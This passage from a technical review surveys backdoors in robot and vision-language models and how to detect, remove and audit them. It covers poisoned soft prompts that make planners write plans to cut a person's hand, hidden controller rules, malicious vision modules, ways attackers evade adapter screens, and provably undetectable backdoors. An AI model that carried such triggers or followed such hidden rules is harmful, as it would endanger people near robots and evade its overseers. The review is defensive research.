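Reacher is the exception, and the only planner task on which the team tested the repairs. The patch alone cut a clean model's success on Reacher from 81% to 52%. After clean fine-tuning, the tampered model succeeded 81% of the time without the patch and 8% with it. The patch by itself could account for 29 points of that 73-point drop, leaving 44 for the backdoor. The backdoor clearly survived, but its effect was smaller than the raw figures suggest. The block-pushing task would have given a cleaner test.

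### Other repair tests on world models

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, tested their own backdoor against procedures adapted from three existing defences, and none fully removed it while keeping normal performance. The defences were fine-pruning; Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger; and SHINE, which looks for the features that set off the bad behaviour and retrains the controller to rely on them less. The attacker in this study supplied a finished controller along with the world model, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of Riaño and colleagues.

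In *ADE*, He and Zhang (2026) describe a more precise repair, which calculates the necessary changes to a Dreamer model's weights directly, without further training. It removed triggers from two simulated robots' models 4.4 times faster than fine-tuning did. The method needs the poisoned training steps and statistics that the developer saved during pretraining. A publisher who discovered bad data could therefore use it to issue a corrected checkpoint, but it would not help a user who has only the downloaded model and suspects a backdoor.

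### Larger models

The tests used small systems, which may understate how useful repair is. Anyone who distrusts a copy of LeWorldModel can train a new one in an afternoon. Repair matters for models that are too expensive to replace, and nobody has published a comparable test of these four methods on such a model.

Much of the basic design does carry over. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a large video model that planned movements toward goal images on real Franka arms in two laboratories and completed 65% and 80% of trials on its two pick-and-place tasks. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales up the same approach and searches for actions with the same kind of planner as LeWorldModel. That kind of planner chooses actions using predicted latent states, so a false state could cause it to choose the wrong actions here too.

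These larger systems might be harder to repair. *RoboJEPA* keeps the V-JEPA encoder frozen and trains only the predictor, so any tampering in the encoder would survive, as INFUSE did in the parts of VLAs that fine-tuning hardly changes. Aggressive repair would also be less worthwhile for a large model, because it would damage the general skills that users download the model for, and a user with a few hundred recordings could not restore them.

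A larger model could also help the defender, because it might tolerate more pruning or stronger fine-tuning before its normal performance suffers. The results for 15 million weights don't show whether it would.

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, found some evidence that an attack on a larger kind of model can reach a controller trained on clean data. They poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning clips for an open driving model that predicts video, so that it forecast a clear road when the trigger was present. They then froze the model and used clean data to train the module that plans the car's path. In 86.2% of triggered tests, the model erased the hazard from its forecast and the planned path continued forward, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. They scored the planned paths but didn't simulate the resulting drives or test any repairs.

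The repair experiments also took place entirely in simulation. Riaño and colleagues did not photograph a printed trigger with a real camera, where lighting and viewing angle might weaken it, and they did not test world models that generate training data. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that one compromised generator could produce poisoned demonstrations for many VLAs. Repairing the generator afterwards would not fix the demonstrations it had already produced or the robots trained on them.

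## Unlearning a backdoor with and without its trigger

Fine-tuning and pruning on clean data mostly leave a backdoor in place, because clean data never activates it. A defender who has the trigger, or something that works like it, can target the backdoor directly. Researchers have developed this approach most fully for image models.

### Subtracting a backdoor

Fine-tuning a model on a new task changes its weights, and researchers call the full list of changes a task vector. Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding a task vector to the original model gives it the new skill, while subtracting it makes the model worse at that task and has little effect on others. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, treat a backdoor as another learned task whose vector a defender can subtract.

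The defender collects a small set of triggered examples, each paired with the answer the attacker wants, and briefly fine-tunes the suspect model on them. This makes the backdoor stronger. The resulting change in the weights shows which way the backdoor lies, so the defender goes back to the suspect model and moves its weights in the opposite direction:

τ = θ₊ − θ

θ_repaired = θ − ατ

θ stands for the suspect model's weights, θ₊ for its weights after the extra fine-tuning, and τ for the difference between them. α sets how far the defender moves the weights. The defender tries several values of α and checks each on a separate set of images.

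Suppose a model has only two weights. Ordinary training set the first to 0.80, and poisoned examples moved the second from 0 to 0.30. The suspect model is therefore (0.80, 0.30). Fine-tuning it on triggered examples gives (0.81, 0.40). With α = 3, the repair is

τ = (0.81, 0.40) − (0.80, 0.30) = (0.01, 0.10)

θ_repaired = (0.80, 0.30) − 3 × (0.01, 0.10) = (0.77, 0.00)

The second weight is back at zero, so the backdoor is gone. The first weight has fallen from 0.80 to 0.77, which would slightly reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. With α = 1, the second weight would still be 0.20, and with α = 6 it would overshoot to −0.30.

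The method depends on the backdoor and the ordinary skills lying in mostly separate directions in weight space. Otherwise, subtracting the backdoor would damage those skills too. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this separation by splitting a backdoored model's weight changes into a clean part and a trigger part. Over a wide range of settings, a model with both parts gave nearly the same answers as a model with only the part relevant to each image. They cite earlier findings that the separation is stronger in larger models, which would make the method more promising for VLAs.

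### Results with a known trigger

Abdelraheem and colleagues ran most of their tests on CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to match images with text. CLIP is a reasonable stand-in for part of a robot model because it is closely related to SigLIP, one of OpenVLA's two image encoders. The method also worked on DINO, the predecessor of OpenVLA's other encoder. There it cut attack success from about 99% to 0.1% or less and lowered accuracy by roughly five points.

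In the main known-trigger tests, they poisoned 3% of the training images in three standard datasets, using either a small patch, a faint overlay or a slight warping of the image as the trigger. They then subtracted each backdoor using 2,000 triggered examples. Attack success fell from 91–100% to at most 2%, and ordinary accuracy fell by one to four points.

A vector calculated from one model also removed the same trigger from models trained on other datasets. At most 5.1% of the attacks still worked, although in one case accuracy dropped from 74.8% to 62.9%. If many companies fine-tune the same checkpoint, a publisher that discovered a backdoor might release the vector as a patch, and the companies could subtract it from their own versions without sharing their data. Nobody seems to have tried this with robot models.

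Collecting more triggered examples brought no clear improvement. The repair depends much more on having the right trigger, which a robot maker usually lacks, than on having a lot of data.

### Reconstructing the trigger by search

A defender can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, an existing method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model represent all images in nearly the same way. They pasted the pattern onto clean images, recorded the model's answers, and used these image-answer pairs in place of real triggered examples.

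They tested this on CLIP models that they had backdoored with 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned. For comparison, they repaired the models with CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning method that needs no trigger. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on ordinary images.

| Repair | Examples | Patch | Overlay | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 84.5%, 61.7% | 99.7%, 61.4% | 93.1%, 61.3% |
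| CleanCLIP | 100,000 clean | 4.1%, 51.4% | 0.1%, 51.0% | 0.0%, 51.1% |
| Subtraction, known trigger | 1,500 triggered | 0.4%, 59.3% | 0.1%, 60.5% | 0.1%, 60.1% |
| Subtraction, reconstructed trigger | clean images only | 0.3%, 60.3% | 0.9%, 55.6% | 0.6%, 56.9% |

Subtraction with the reconstructed trigger removed the backdoor about as well as subtraction with the real one, but it lowered accuracy more for two of the three triggers. CleanCLIP also removed most of the backdoors, but it lowered accuracy by about ten points and damaged the model's general knowledge more. On CIFAR100, an image set not used in the repair, the model with the overlay backdoor scored 64.7% before repair, 52.3% after CleanCLIP and 64.9% after subtraction with the known trigger.

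Deciding when to stop subtracting is difficult because a defender without the real trigger can measure only how well the reconstructed one works. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the real attack kept weakening even after the reconstructed trigger had stopped working. They therefore kept increasing α for about ten more steps, stopping sooner if accuracy fell below 90% of its starting value.

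With a larger CLIP model they set that limit at 98%, and the patch backdoor partly survived. The real trigger still worked 15.3% of the time after subtraction with the reconstructed trigger, compared with 0.1% after subtraction with the real one. The stricter limit may have stopped the repair too early. A defender who had only the reconstructed trigger would see good accuracy and find that this trigger no longer worked, but would have no way of knowing that the real one still worked about 15% of the time.

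Subtraction was still more dependable than gradient ascent, an older unlearning method that trains the model not to give the attacker's answer. With real triggers, one or two rounds of gradient ascent could match subtraction, but further rounds often ruined the model's accuracy. When gradient ascent used reconstructed triggers, the overlay attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one.

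DECREE can also give a warning before any repair, because a clean model needs a much larger pattern than a backdoored one. On the larger CLIP model, the pattern was 30.1% of the maximum size when the model was clean and 1.9% to 4.4% when it was backdoored. Abdelraheem and colleagues describe the backdoored patterns as an order of magnitude smaller, but this overstates the difference for the smaller model, where the pattern was 9.2% for the warping backdoor and 14.7% for a clean model. They measured only one clean model of each size, so it is hard to tell whether 9.2% would be unusual for a clean model.

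In one case, the researchers nearly misidentified the attacker's target. The reconstructed trigger made the backdoored model answer "television", but an untampered CLIP model gave the same answer. When they compared the two models' scores for every possible answer, the largest difference was for "banana", the real target. Without a clean model for comparison, they would have tried to unlearn the wrong behaviour.

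DECREE also fails to detect some attacks, including BadCLIP, which was designed for this kind of model, so there was no reconstructed trigger to use for subtraction. On the larger model, BadCLIP still succeeded 73.6% of the time after CleanCLIP, compared with 0.1% after subtraction with the real trigger.

Robots would make the search harder. DECREE looks for patterns in images, so it could not find a trigger that is a word or, as in *State Backdoor*, the arm's starting position. The attacker's target would also be harder to identify, because a VLA produces a long series of movements instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers as a classifier does. An attack that only makes the robot fail has no single target. Some robotics researchers have taken up trigger reconstruction. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), which presents a run-time defence, describes a method called UNICORN in the set-up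 for its experiments with two-armed desktop robots.

### Removing suspicious directions without a trigger

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces OrthoPurify, a method that removes a backdoor without using its trigger. The defender needs a trusted copy of the weights from before the suspect fine-tuning and a few clean examples (64 in the main tests).

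The defender subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones to see what the fine-tuning changed, then uses singular value decomposition to break each layer's change into a ranked list of directions and keeps the top ten. Next, the defender fine-tunes the original model on the clean examples for eight steps, which is far too few to train it properly but enough to show the directions in which training on clean data would move the weights.

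When Yang and colleagues compared the two sets of directions, most of them nearly matched, with angles below 30 degrees. A few in the backdoored models stood at more than 70 degrees to anything in the clean ones. OrthoPurify removes every direction beyond 50 degrees:

W_repaired = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

W is a layer's weights in the suspect model, ΔW is the change the suspect fine-tuning made, and the columns of D are the directions to remove. The repair took 46 seconds on one GPU.

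OrthoPurify reduced attack success to zero in all 24 combinations of two vision-language models, two tasks and six attacks. The models had seven and eight billion weights, and each combination was measured on 512 images. Fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples was much less reliable, and in one case lowered attack success only from 99.4% to 98.4%. OrthoPurify mostly preserved ordinary performance. The largest loss was on a question-answering score, which fell from 70.2 to 61.4.

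The choice of directions matters. Removing the same number of directions at random from the top ten left average attack success between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack.

These results may also help explain why resetting a VLA's most-changed modules worked unevenly in the tests by Fu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues found that backdoored and clean fine-tuning changed the weights by almost the same amounts, and that only some directions of change differed. If VLAs behave the same way, ranking modules by how much they changed is a poor way to find a backdoor.

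The zero success rates need careful interpretation because the test counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer contained the attacker's exact phrase. In the world-model repairs by Riaño and colleagues, pruning eliminated the attacker's chosen action, but the robot still fell over when it saw the trigger. A vision-language model could likewise stop producing the phrase and still describe triggered images badly. Yang and colleagues show a few normal-looking descriptions after repair but report no scores for triggered images, and the CLIP tests have the same gap.

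An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can also train the backdoor to stay closer to the directions of honest fine-tuning. With the 50-degree limit, this attack still succeeded more than 91% of the time in most of the settings where the backdoor worked at all. Lowering the limit to 20 degrees brought attack success back to zero with little loss of normal performance. Yang and colleagues advise using the lowest limit that preserves normal performance. This seems sensible, but they tested it on only one model and one type of trigger.

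A defender cannot use OrthoPurify to detect whether a model has a backdoor, because it also finds directions to remove in clean models. Removing them did little harm in three of four tests and lowered the score from 71.0 to 66.9 in the fourth. A robot maker could therefore run it as a precaution.

Like weight resetting, the method needs a trusted original, so it would not help against INFUSE, which puts the backdoor in the base model. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes another repair that uses clean data. This repair works on individual channels in the layers connecting the image encoder to the language model.

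### Unlearning tests on robot models

Nobody appears to have published a test of task-vector subtraction or OrthoPurify on a backdoored VLA. Model structure is no obstacle, since OpenVLA has an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model, like the models that Yang and colleagues repaired, and is about the same size. But nobody has checked whether a few steps of training on robot demonstrations would reveal the directions of clean fine-tuning as clearly as training on image captions does.

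In the closest test on a VLA, *TMT* repaired a backdoored model by training it to ignore the trigger. The training images come from two copies of a scene, one with the trigger and one without. The robot takes the same actions in both, chosen in the clean scene, so the camera images stay matched. The defender therefore needs the trigger and a way to keep the two scenes synchronized, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a real robot.

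*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) tested unlearning on OpenVLA and a version of Pi-0, but it targeted unwanted behaviours named in advance, such as responding to an unsafe instruction, and its main experiments had no planted backdoor. The defender supplies examples of the behaviour to remove, examples of behaviour to keep, and similar-looking cases that the model must still handle correctly. The method then trains small adapters in the image encoder, the connecting network and the language model.

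On OpenVLA, the better unlearning method left the unwanted behaviour in 5% of tests, and the robot completed 78% of its tasks. Gradient ascent suppressed the behaviour equally well, but the robot completed only 40% of its tasks. Even the better method reduced accuracy by 21 points on the behaviours it was supposed to preserve, a large loss for removing one fault.

When they edited only the image encoder, the unwanted behaviour remained in 12% of tests, so a backdoor repair that works on CLIP alone may not be enough for a VLA. Compressing the model after unlearning also brought some of the behaviour back. At 4 bits per weight, the rate rose from 5% to 8% for their method and from 5% to 16% for gradient ascent. A robot maker should therefore test a repaired model again after compressing it.

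### What a periodic audit would involve

A robot maker could combine these methods into an audit that it runs repeatedly. The audit would start with a stored reference checkpoint, ideally the publisher's signed original, and its digest. The auditor would also need a list of candidate triggers, which could include triggers from published attacks, objects and words common at the robot's workplace, unusual starting positions, and any patterns found by a search.

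The auditor would then run the robot's tasks on both the suspect model and a clean control model, with and without each candidate. If a candidate made the suspect model fail much more often than the control, the auditor would attempt the same repair on both models and repeat all the tests.

The control matters because a clean model can show the "backdoor" behaviour too. In one of He and Zhang's tests of repairing world models, the trigger made a model reverse the predicted velocity of a walking robot 90.6% of the time. After the repair, this happened 8.3% of the time. A model trained without any poisoned data did it 7.8% of the time, so the repair had removed almost all of the poison's effect.

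He and Zhang could train that control because their models are small. A robot maker using a large VLA would more likely make its control by fine-tuning the publisher's original on demonstrations it trusts. If the original contains the backdoor, this control will have it too, and the comparison will show no difference. A model from an unrelated publisher would avoid that problem, but it would differ in many other ways.

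The number of trials an auditor needs depends heavily on how often the robot succeeds without a trigger. Suppose a clean robot completes 95% of its tasks, and the auditor runs 12 trials with each candidate trigger and flags any candidate that produces three or more failures. This test would catch about 98% of triggers that cut the success rate to 50%, and would flag about 2% of harmless objects. Testing 50 candidates would take 600 trials and produce, on average, one false alarm to recheck.

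If the clean robot completes only 46% of its tasks, as Praxis-1 did on RoboLab-120, the same rule would flag almost everything. Detecting a trigger that halves this success rate would take about 60 trials with the trigger and 60 without. That is practical in simulation, but testing a long list of candidates on a physical arm would take days.

The auditor should record the digests of every file tested, the candidates, the number of trials and the success rates with and without the trigger. The auditor would need to repeat the audit after each fine-tuning run, new adapter or compression. New data can also reintroduce poison. Yang and colleagues retrained repaired models on poisoned examples, and as few as 50 restored high attack success in models repaired by pruning. Models repaired with OrthoPurify regained the backdoor more slowly.

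Researchers have tried many of these steps separately, but there seems to be no published trial of the whole procedure on a robot model.

| Part of the audit | Closest published trial |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a stored reference checkpoint | Fu and colleagues, on backdoored VLAs |
| Search for candidate triggers, then repair | Abdelraheem and colleagues, on CLIP |
| Repair with a trigger the defender already has | *TMT*, on VLAs |
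| Clean control given the same repair | Riaño and colleagues, on small world models |
| New test after compression | Ranjan and Polyzou, on OpenVLA without a planted backdoor |
| Permanent record and regular schedule | None, so this part is still a proposal |

### What a passed audit leaves open

Passing an audit clears a model only of the triggers the auditor tried. Testing triggers one at a time may not be enough, because one of the attacks in *TMT* uses a word together with a mark in the image. With 100 candidate words and 100 candidate marks, there are 10,000 pairs to test.

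*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can misuse unlearning to change a backdoor's state. For example, the attacker could use a data deletion request to remove a backdoor shortly before an audit.

Proving that unlearning took place is a separate problem. Suppose a laboratory discovers that it contributed bad demonstrations and asks a model's publisher to remove their influence. The publisher may say it has done so, but the laboratory sees only a new checkpoint.

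In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed a statistical test of whether a model's publisher has complied with a request to delete data. Before handing over the data, its owner marks some of it with a harmless private backdoor. After requesting deletion, the owner tries the private trigger on the new model. Suppose the trigger works 80% of the time on a model trained with the data and 10% of the time on one trained without it. In 30 tries, it would succeed about 24 times if the publisher had ignored the request and about 3 times if the publisher had complied.

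In the experiments, 30 tries were enough to keep the rates of both false accusations and missed violations below one in a thousand. This required 5% of users to take part and each of them to mark half of their data. The test also worked when the company used a backdoor defence to weaken the marks. But the experiments used image and text classifiers, and half is a lot of data for a robotics laboratory to alter. Owners must also mark their data before contributing it, so the test is no use for older demonstrations that carry no mark.

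The test checks whether the marked data still influences the model. It can't show that the publisher deleted the files or that the model has no other backdoor.

### Backdoors that no auditor could find

Audits also have a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected in practice.

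In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a hidden check for a digital signature, which an applicant can encode in tiny changes to the numbers on the form. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. An auditor who can only submit applications and look at the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one case where this model differs from one without the backdoor. The proof therefore assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time, and signing checkpoints relies on the same assumption.

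An auditor who can read the weights might still notice the hidden check. For two simple types of model, however, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor so that even an auditor with all the weights and training data can't distinguish the model from an honest one. The trainer uses the correct data and training procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems are hard to solve, one involving lattices and the other involving hidden structure in random data.

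The stronger result applies to a method called random Fourier features and to networks with a single hidden layer, so it doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a VLA's weights. The signature construction works for any classifier, but its trigger has to reach the model exactly as the attacker wrote it. A camera's noise would probably spoil a signature hidden in precise pixel values. The backdoors tested on robots are also much cruder. Still, the proofs rule out any audit guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model.

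Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature-based backdoor can survive additional gradient descent, the procedure used in ordinary fine-tuning. They left open whether the backdoors hidden in the random numbers can survive it too.

They suggest looking for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. One is to verify the training, so that a dishonest trainer can't depart from the agreed procedure. The customer would have to supply the random numbers or get proof that they were random, because a trainer who only commits to a random seed in advance could choose a bad one. This works when the customer knows exactly what training it wants and is buying only computing power. It is much harder when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise, as a robot maker usually is.

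Adding random noise to each input can also hide small changes made by an attacker. The user needs to know how large those changes might be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can make them larger. A physical object in front of a robot's camera is already a large change, and enough noise to hide it would probably also hide what the robot is working on.

In 2024, Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a backdoor can in some cases be removed without first being detected. The user queries the model on many randomly altered versions of an input and combines the answers, so that a backdoor can't control the result. The proofs apply only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as one close to a linear or polynomial function. Nobody has shown that the correct movements for a robot arm follow such a pattern.

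## Poisoned adapters and add-on modules in language-planned robots

Auditing a single model isn't enough when several models control a robot together, as in robots where a language model only writes the plan. If someone asks such a robot to put the rubbish in the bin, the language model lists the steps, a vision module locates the rubbish and the bin in the camera image, and a third module turns each step into movements.

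A robot maker can buy these parts from different suppliers. The planner may be a general-purpose language model on another company's server, with a contractor's adapter for kitchen work and an instruction file from someone else. The vision module may be an online service. Each supplier could introduce a backdoor without changing any other supplier's part. One advantage of this design over a VLA is that the plan is text that a person or a program can read before the robot moves.

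### A poisoned soft prompt

In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University tested how little of such a system an attacker needs to control. They describe robots that share a language model on a central server but each have their own soft prompt, a short series of vectors that the model processes along with the user's command. Developers train these vectors on example plans to adapt the model to a particular kind of work. A soft prompt is a very small adapter. For Llama-2-7B, the 64 vectors in the study contain about 260,000 numbers, or 0.004% as many as the model.

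The attacker poisons the training of the soft prompt and leaves the language model on the server unmodified. A trigger word in a command then leads the planner to write a harmful plan.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested the attack on seven open language models, the largest with eight billion weights, using household tasks from the VirtualHome simulator. Attack success, measured as the share of the attacker's steps that appear in the plan, was between 97.3% and 100%. If the attacker wants the robot to find a knife, pick it up and cut someone's hand, a plan with only two of these steps scores 67%. Even so, an average of 97.3% means at least 92% of the plans contained all three steps.

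Without a trigger, the poisoned planners almost never included a harmful step. The team ran six tasks in VirtualHome with five of the models to check whether their ordinary plans still worked. All five had a higher average success rate after the attack than before. For Llama-2-7B, the average rose from 68.8% to 70.7%, but success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5% and success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. These swings probably reflect differences between training runs, since nothing in the attack would improve the television task, so a buyer who noticed poor performance on one task would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

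The team also showed that a real robot could carry out a harmful plan. When they asked an arm on a mobile base to serve an apple and included a trigger word in the command, the planner generated a plan to cut a toy hand with a toy knife. They reported no success rate for this demonstration.

One of their other results could help an auditor. They trained a version with ten triggers on GPT2-Large, the smallest model, and found that up to 2.5% of commands with an unrelated extra word also produced the harmful plan. At that rate, an auditor who added random words to 200 ordinary commands would see about five harmful plans without knowing any trigger. The robot wouldn't have to move during this test. But the main experiments used two triggers, and the paper doesn't report how often unrelated words produce the harmful plan in that version.

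### PROTEA, a checker for written plans

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same team, presents a plan checker. The checker first removes from the description of the robot's surroundings any objects that the plan doesn't involve. A second language model, the judge, then decides whether each step is harmful, given the steps before it. If the step is safe, another call to a language model updates the description. These updates matter because a plan can spread harm over several steps. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do something else, and later serve coffee in the same cup.

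To test the checker, the team took 750 ordinary VirtualHome plans and created harmful versions by inserting 91 harmful behaviours. They compared PROTEA with a much simpler check, in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. In the table, recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

| Judge | Whole plan: recall, precision | PROTEA: recall, precision |
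|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0%, 90.2% | 92.4%, 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5%, 96.3% | 85.6%, 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5%, 92.9% | 94.6%, 68.9% |

With these judges, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than the simple check and wrongly stopped many more safe ones. Some judges objected when the robot merely approached a rubbish bin. A robot maker with a good judge would therefore do better with the simple check. But PROTEA helped three weaker judges. Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of the harmful plans when reading whole plans, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%, and all three caught substantially more with PROTEA.

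Altaweel and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, the share of safe plans that the checker stops. Precision can't replace it, because precision depends on how many of the test plans were harmful. If half were harmful, Grok-3-mini's false-alarm rate would be about 7% with the simple check and 43% with PROTEA. A household robot given 20 safe plans a day would then stop wrongly once or twice a day with the simple check, and eight or nine times with PROTEA.

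PROTEA also needs two language-model calls for every safe step, so a ten-step plan takes twenty calls, compared with one for the simple check. The paper gives no timings, but Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, tested a similar check on a small robot car, using a second language model to compare each command with the user's request. This lowered attack success from 83% to 20% but raised the response time from under a second to eight or nine seconds. If each of PROTEA's calls took as long, checking a ten-step plan would take more than two minutes.

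PROTEA's effectiveness against MuTRAP is unknown because the team tested it on plans they had altered themselves, not on plans from a poisoned planner. The behaviours they inserted covered fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, lost belongings and poisoning, but not cutting a person. A good judge would probably still catch a plan to cut someone's hand, because the harm is so obvious.

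The checker also needs a judge that the robot maker can trust. In the MuTRAP set-up, the model on the server could be that judge, as long as the checker doesn't load the robot's soft prompt.

### A malicious vision module

An attacker can also supply an extra module for an otherwise clean robot. *Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, TrojanRobot, in which the module sits between the planner and the vision model. When the trigger is in view, the module changes the target objects in the planner's queries to the vision model.

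In simulation, the three main variants achieved attack success of 86% to 90% without lowering the robots' ordinary success rate. On a physical arm with 18 everyday tasks, average attack success was only 35% to 56%, partly because the arm often failed at ordinary tasks too. Even without the module, it completed an average of 59% of its tasks. With the two better vision models, it completed 80% and 89%, and attack success was between 48% and 83%. With the two poorer ones, it completed only about a third, and attack success never exceeded 43%.

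Wang and colleagues tried six defences. Four distorted the camera images, for example by blurring them or adding noise, and had little effect. The team could apply the other two, pruning and fine-tuning, only to a basic version of the module with its own trained weights. The three main variants use a large vision-language model through an online service, so a robot maker can't access the model's weights to repair them. Those weights would be clean anyway, because the attacker changes only the model's hidden instructions.

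### Tampered instructions

The backdoor can be even simpler if the attacker supplies the whole controller. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that rents out a language-model controller as an online service. The provider hides a rule in the controller's instructions that makes it misbehave after a rare sequence of the robot's own movements.

They tested this with three language models, three simulated four-legged robots and three room layouts. Each of the 27 combinations had ten trials with the trigger and ten without. The robot had four minutes to leave the room. With the trigger, the attack succeeded in 269 of 270 trials, and in the remaining one the robot left before the experimenters could activate the trigger. Without the trigger, the robots left the room in 240 of 270 trials (89%). The study didn't test an untampered controller, so it can't show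 whether the secret rule affected normal work.

The attack's near-perfect success is unsurprising because the models were following their instructions. The experimenters inserted the trigger into the robot's memory by hand, so the test doesn't show how often the trigger would occur in normal use. Obidov and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms scan instructions for suspicious rules and that robots periodically clear their record of past actions, but they have not tested either idea.

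Attackers already target software agents with malicious "skills", which are downloadable packages of instructions and code. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) analyzed 317 malicious skills and found that 34.1% manipulated the agent's instructions. None of this involved robots, but a robot maker that downloads instruction files from similar sources would face the same risk.

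### Why checking the base model is not enough

| Study | Part with the backdoor | What the attacker left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Soft prompt | Language model on the server |
| Wang and colleagues | Added vision-language module | Planner, original vision model and movement software |
| Obidov and colleagues | Controller's instructions | Language model's weights |

Verifying the base model would have caught none of these attacks. Its files were unaltered, so a signature check would have passed. Fine-tuning, pruning or unlearning on the base model would not have helped either, because it contained no backdoor.

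### Screening adapters by their weights

A robot maker can examine an adapter's weights before loading it. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a classifier to distinguish backdoored adapters from clean ones. They assembled 13,300 adapters of both kinds, mostly for language models. The classifier examines how each adapter changes the model's attention layers, which relate different parts of the input to one another, and learns which patterns of change indicate a backdoor. It can do this without knowing the backdoor's trigger or running the adapter.

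In the main tests, the classifier was right 98.3% to 100% of the time. It also scored above 99% on adapters for an image classifier and a small vision-language model. But these tests used the same kinds of attack the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on one kind often did no better than guessing on another. Training on three kinds and combining several classifiers raised accuracy on a fourth to 90% to 95%. Each new base model generally needs its own classifier, although in one test, 100 example adapters were enough to reach 97% accuracy.

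Sun and colleagues also let an attacker train a copy of the classifier and use it to adjust adapters to fool the original. An attacker needs only one adapter that passes as clean, and in one setting 65% of the adjusted adapters did, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 97.1% and attack success was still 79.1%. These figures are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that such evasion badly damages the adapter.

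Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler screen in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers that describe the size and shape of its weight changes. Their detector classified all 300 test adapters correctly, across three families of language model, but they assumed that the attacker would not try to evade it.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) suggests that robot makers should also compare a model's outputs with and without the adapter. In that study, a language model flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters when it read a one-page summary of their weight changes. When it read a comparison of outputs instead, it flagged 41 of them and one of 48 clean adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out that such tests depend on inputs that resemble the unknown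 trigger. Comparing outputs and inspecting weights therefore complement each other.

None of these detectors has been tried on a robot's adapters. The results may carry over to robot planners, which are often ordinary language models, but are less likely to carry over to VLAs, where a backdoor changes movements instead of text. Training 100 example adapters for OpenVLA would take at most 4,000 to 12,000 processor-hours, judging by the time full fine-tuning takes, so a large company could test the detectors on VLAs.

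PEFTGuard could not have screened the soft prompt in MuTRAP because it checks for changes to the attention weights, which a soft prompt does not alter.

If a screen flags an adapter, the safest response is to discard it. Sun and colleagues also tested repairs on a backdoored adapter for classifying film reviews. The most effective repair blended the model's weights with the clean original's before fine-tuning on clean data. It lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, and accuracy only from 96.9% to 96.1%. This repair suits adapters because the base model is a separate file, which the robot maker can verify and use as the clean original.

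### Checking the parts and then the robot

A check during integration should start with a list of every part that can influence the robot's actions.

| Part | What to record | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Publisher, signature and digests | Signature, and plans for ordinary commands |
| Adapter or soft prompt | Supplier, training data and digest | Training data, weights where a screen exists, and plans with and without it |
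| Vision or other module | Supplier, version and where it runs | Messages entering and leaving it |
| Instruction file | Author, full text and digest | Every rule, especially those that apply only in unusual conditions |
| Assembled robot | Exact version and settings of every part | Complete tasks in simulation, then on the robot |

Training data for a planner is easier to inspect than video demonstrations because it is text. The poisoned examples in MuTRAP explicitly contain harmful steps, so a search for dangerous actions would probably find them. But the supplier would have to hand over the data, and a dishonest one could remove the poisoned examples first.

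Online services are the hardest to check because the provider may refuse to reveal the module's instructions and can change them after a test. A robot maker that wants a fixed version would have to run the module on its own computers, with instructions it can read.

Testing a robot's parts separately can give misleading results about which backdoors could cause physical harm. Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested poisoned adapters in a robot that used ROS 2 middleware. Some backdoors changed the language model's intermediate text but did not reliably affect the commands sent to the wheels. Others did affect those commands and moved a real robot car. Testing only the adapter would not have shown this difference.

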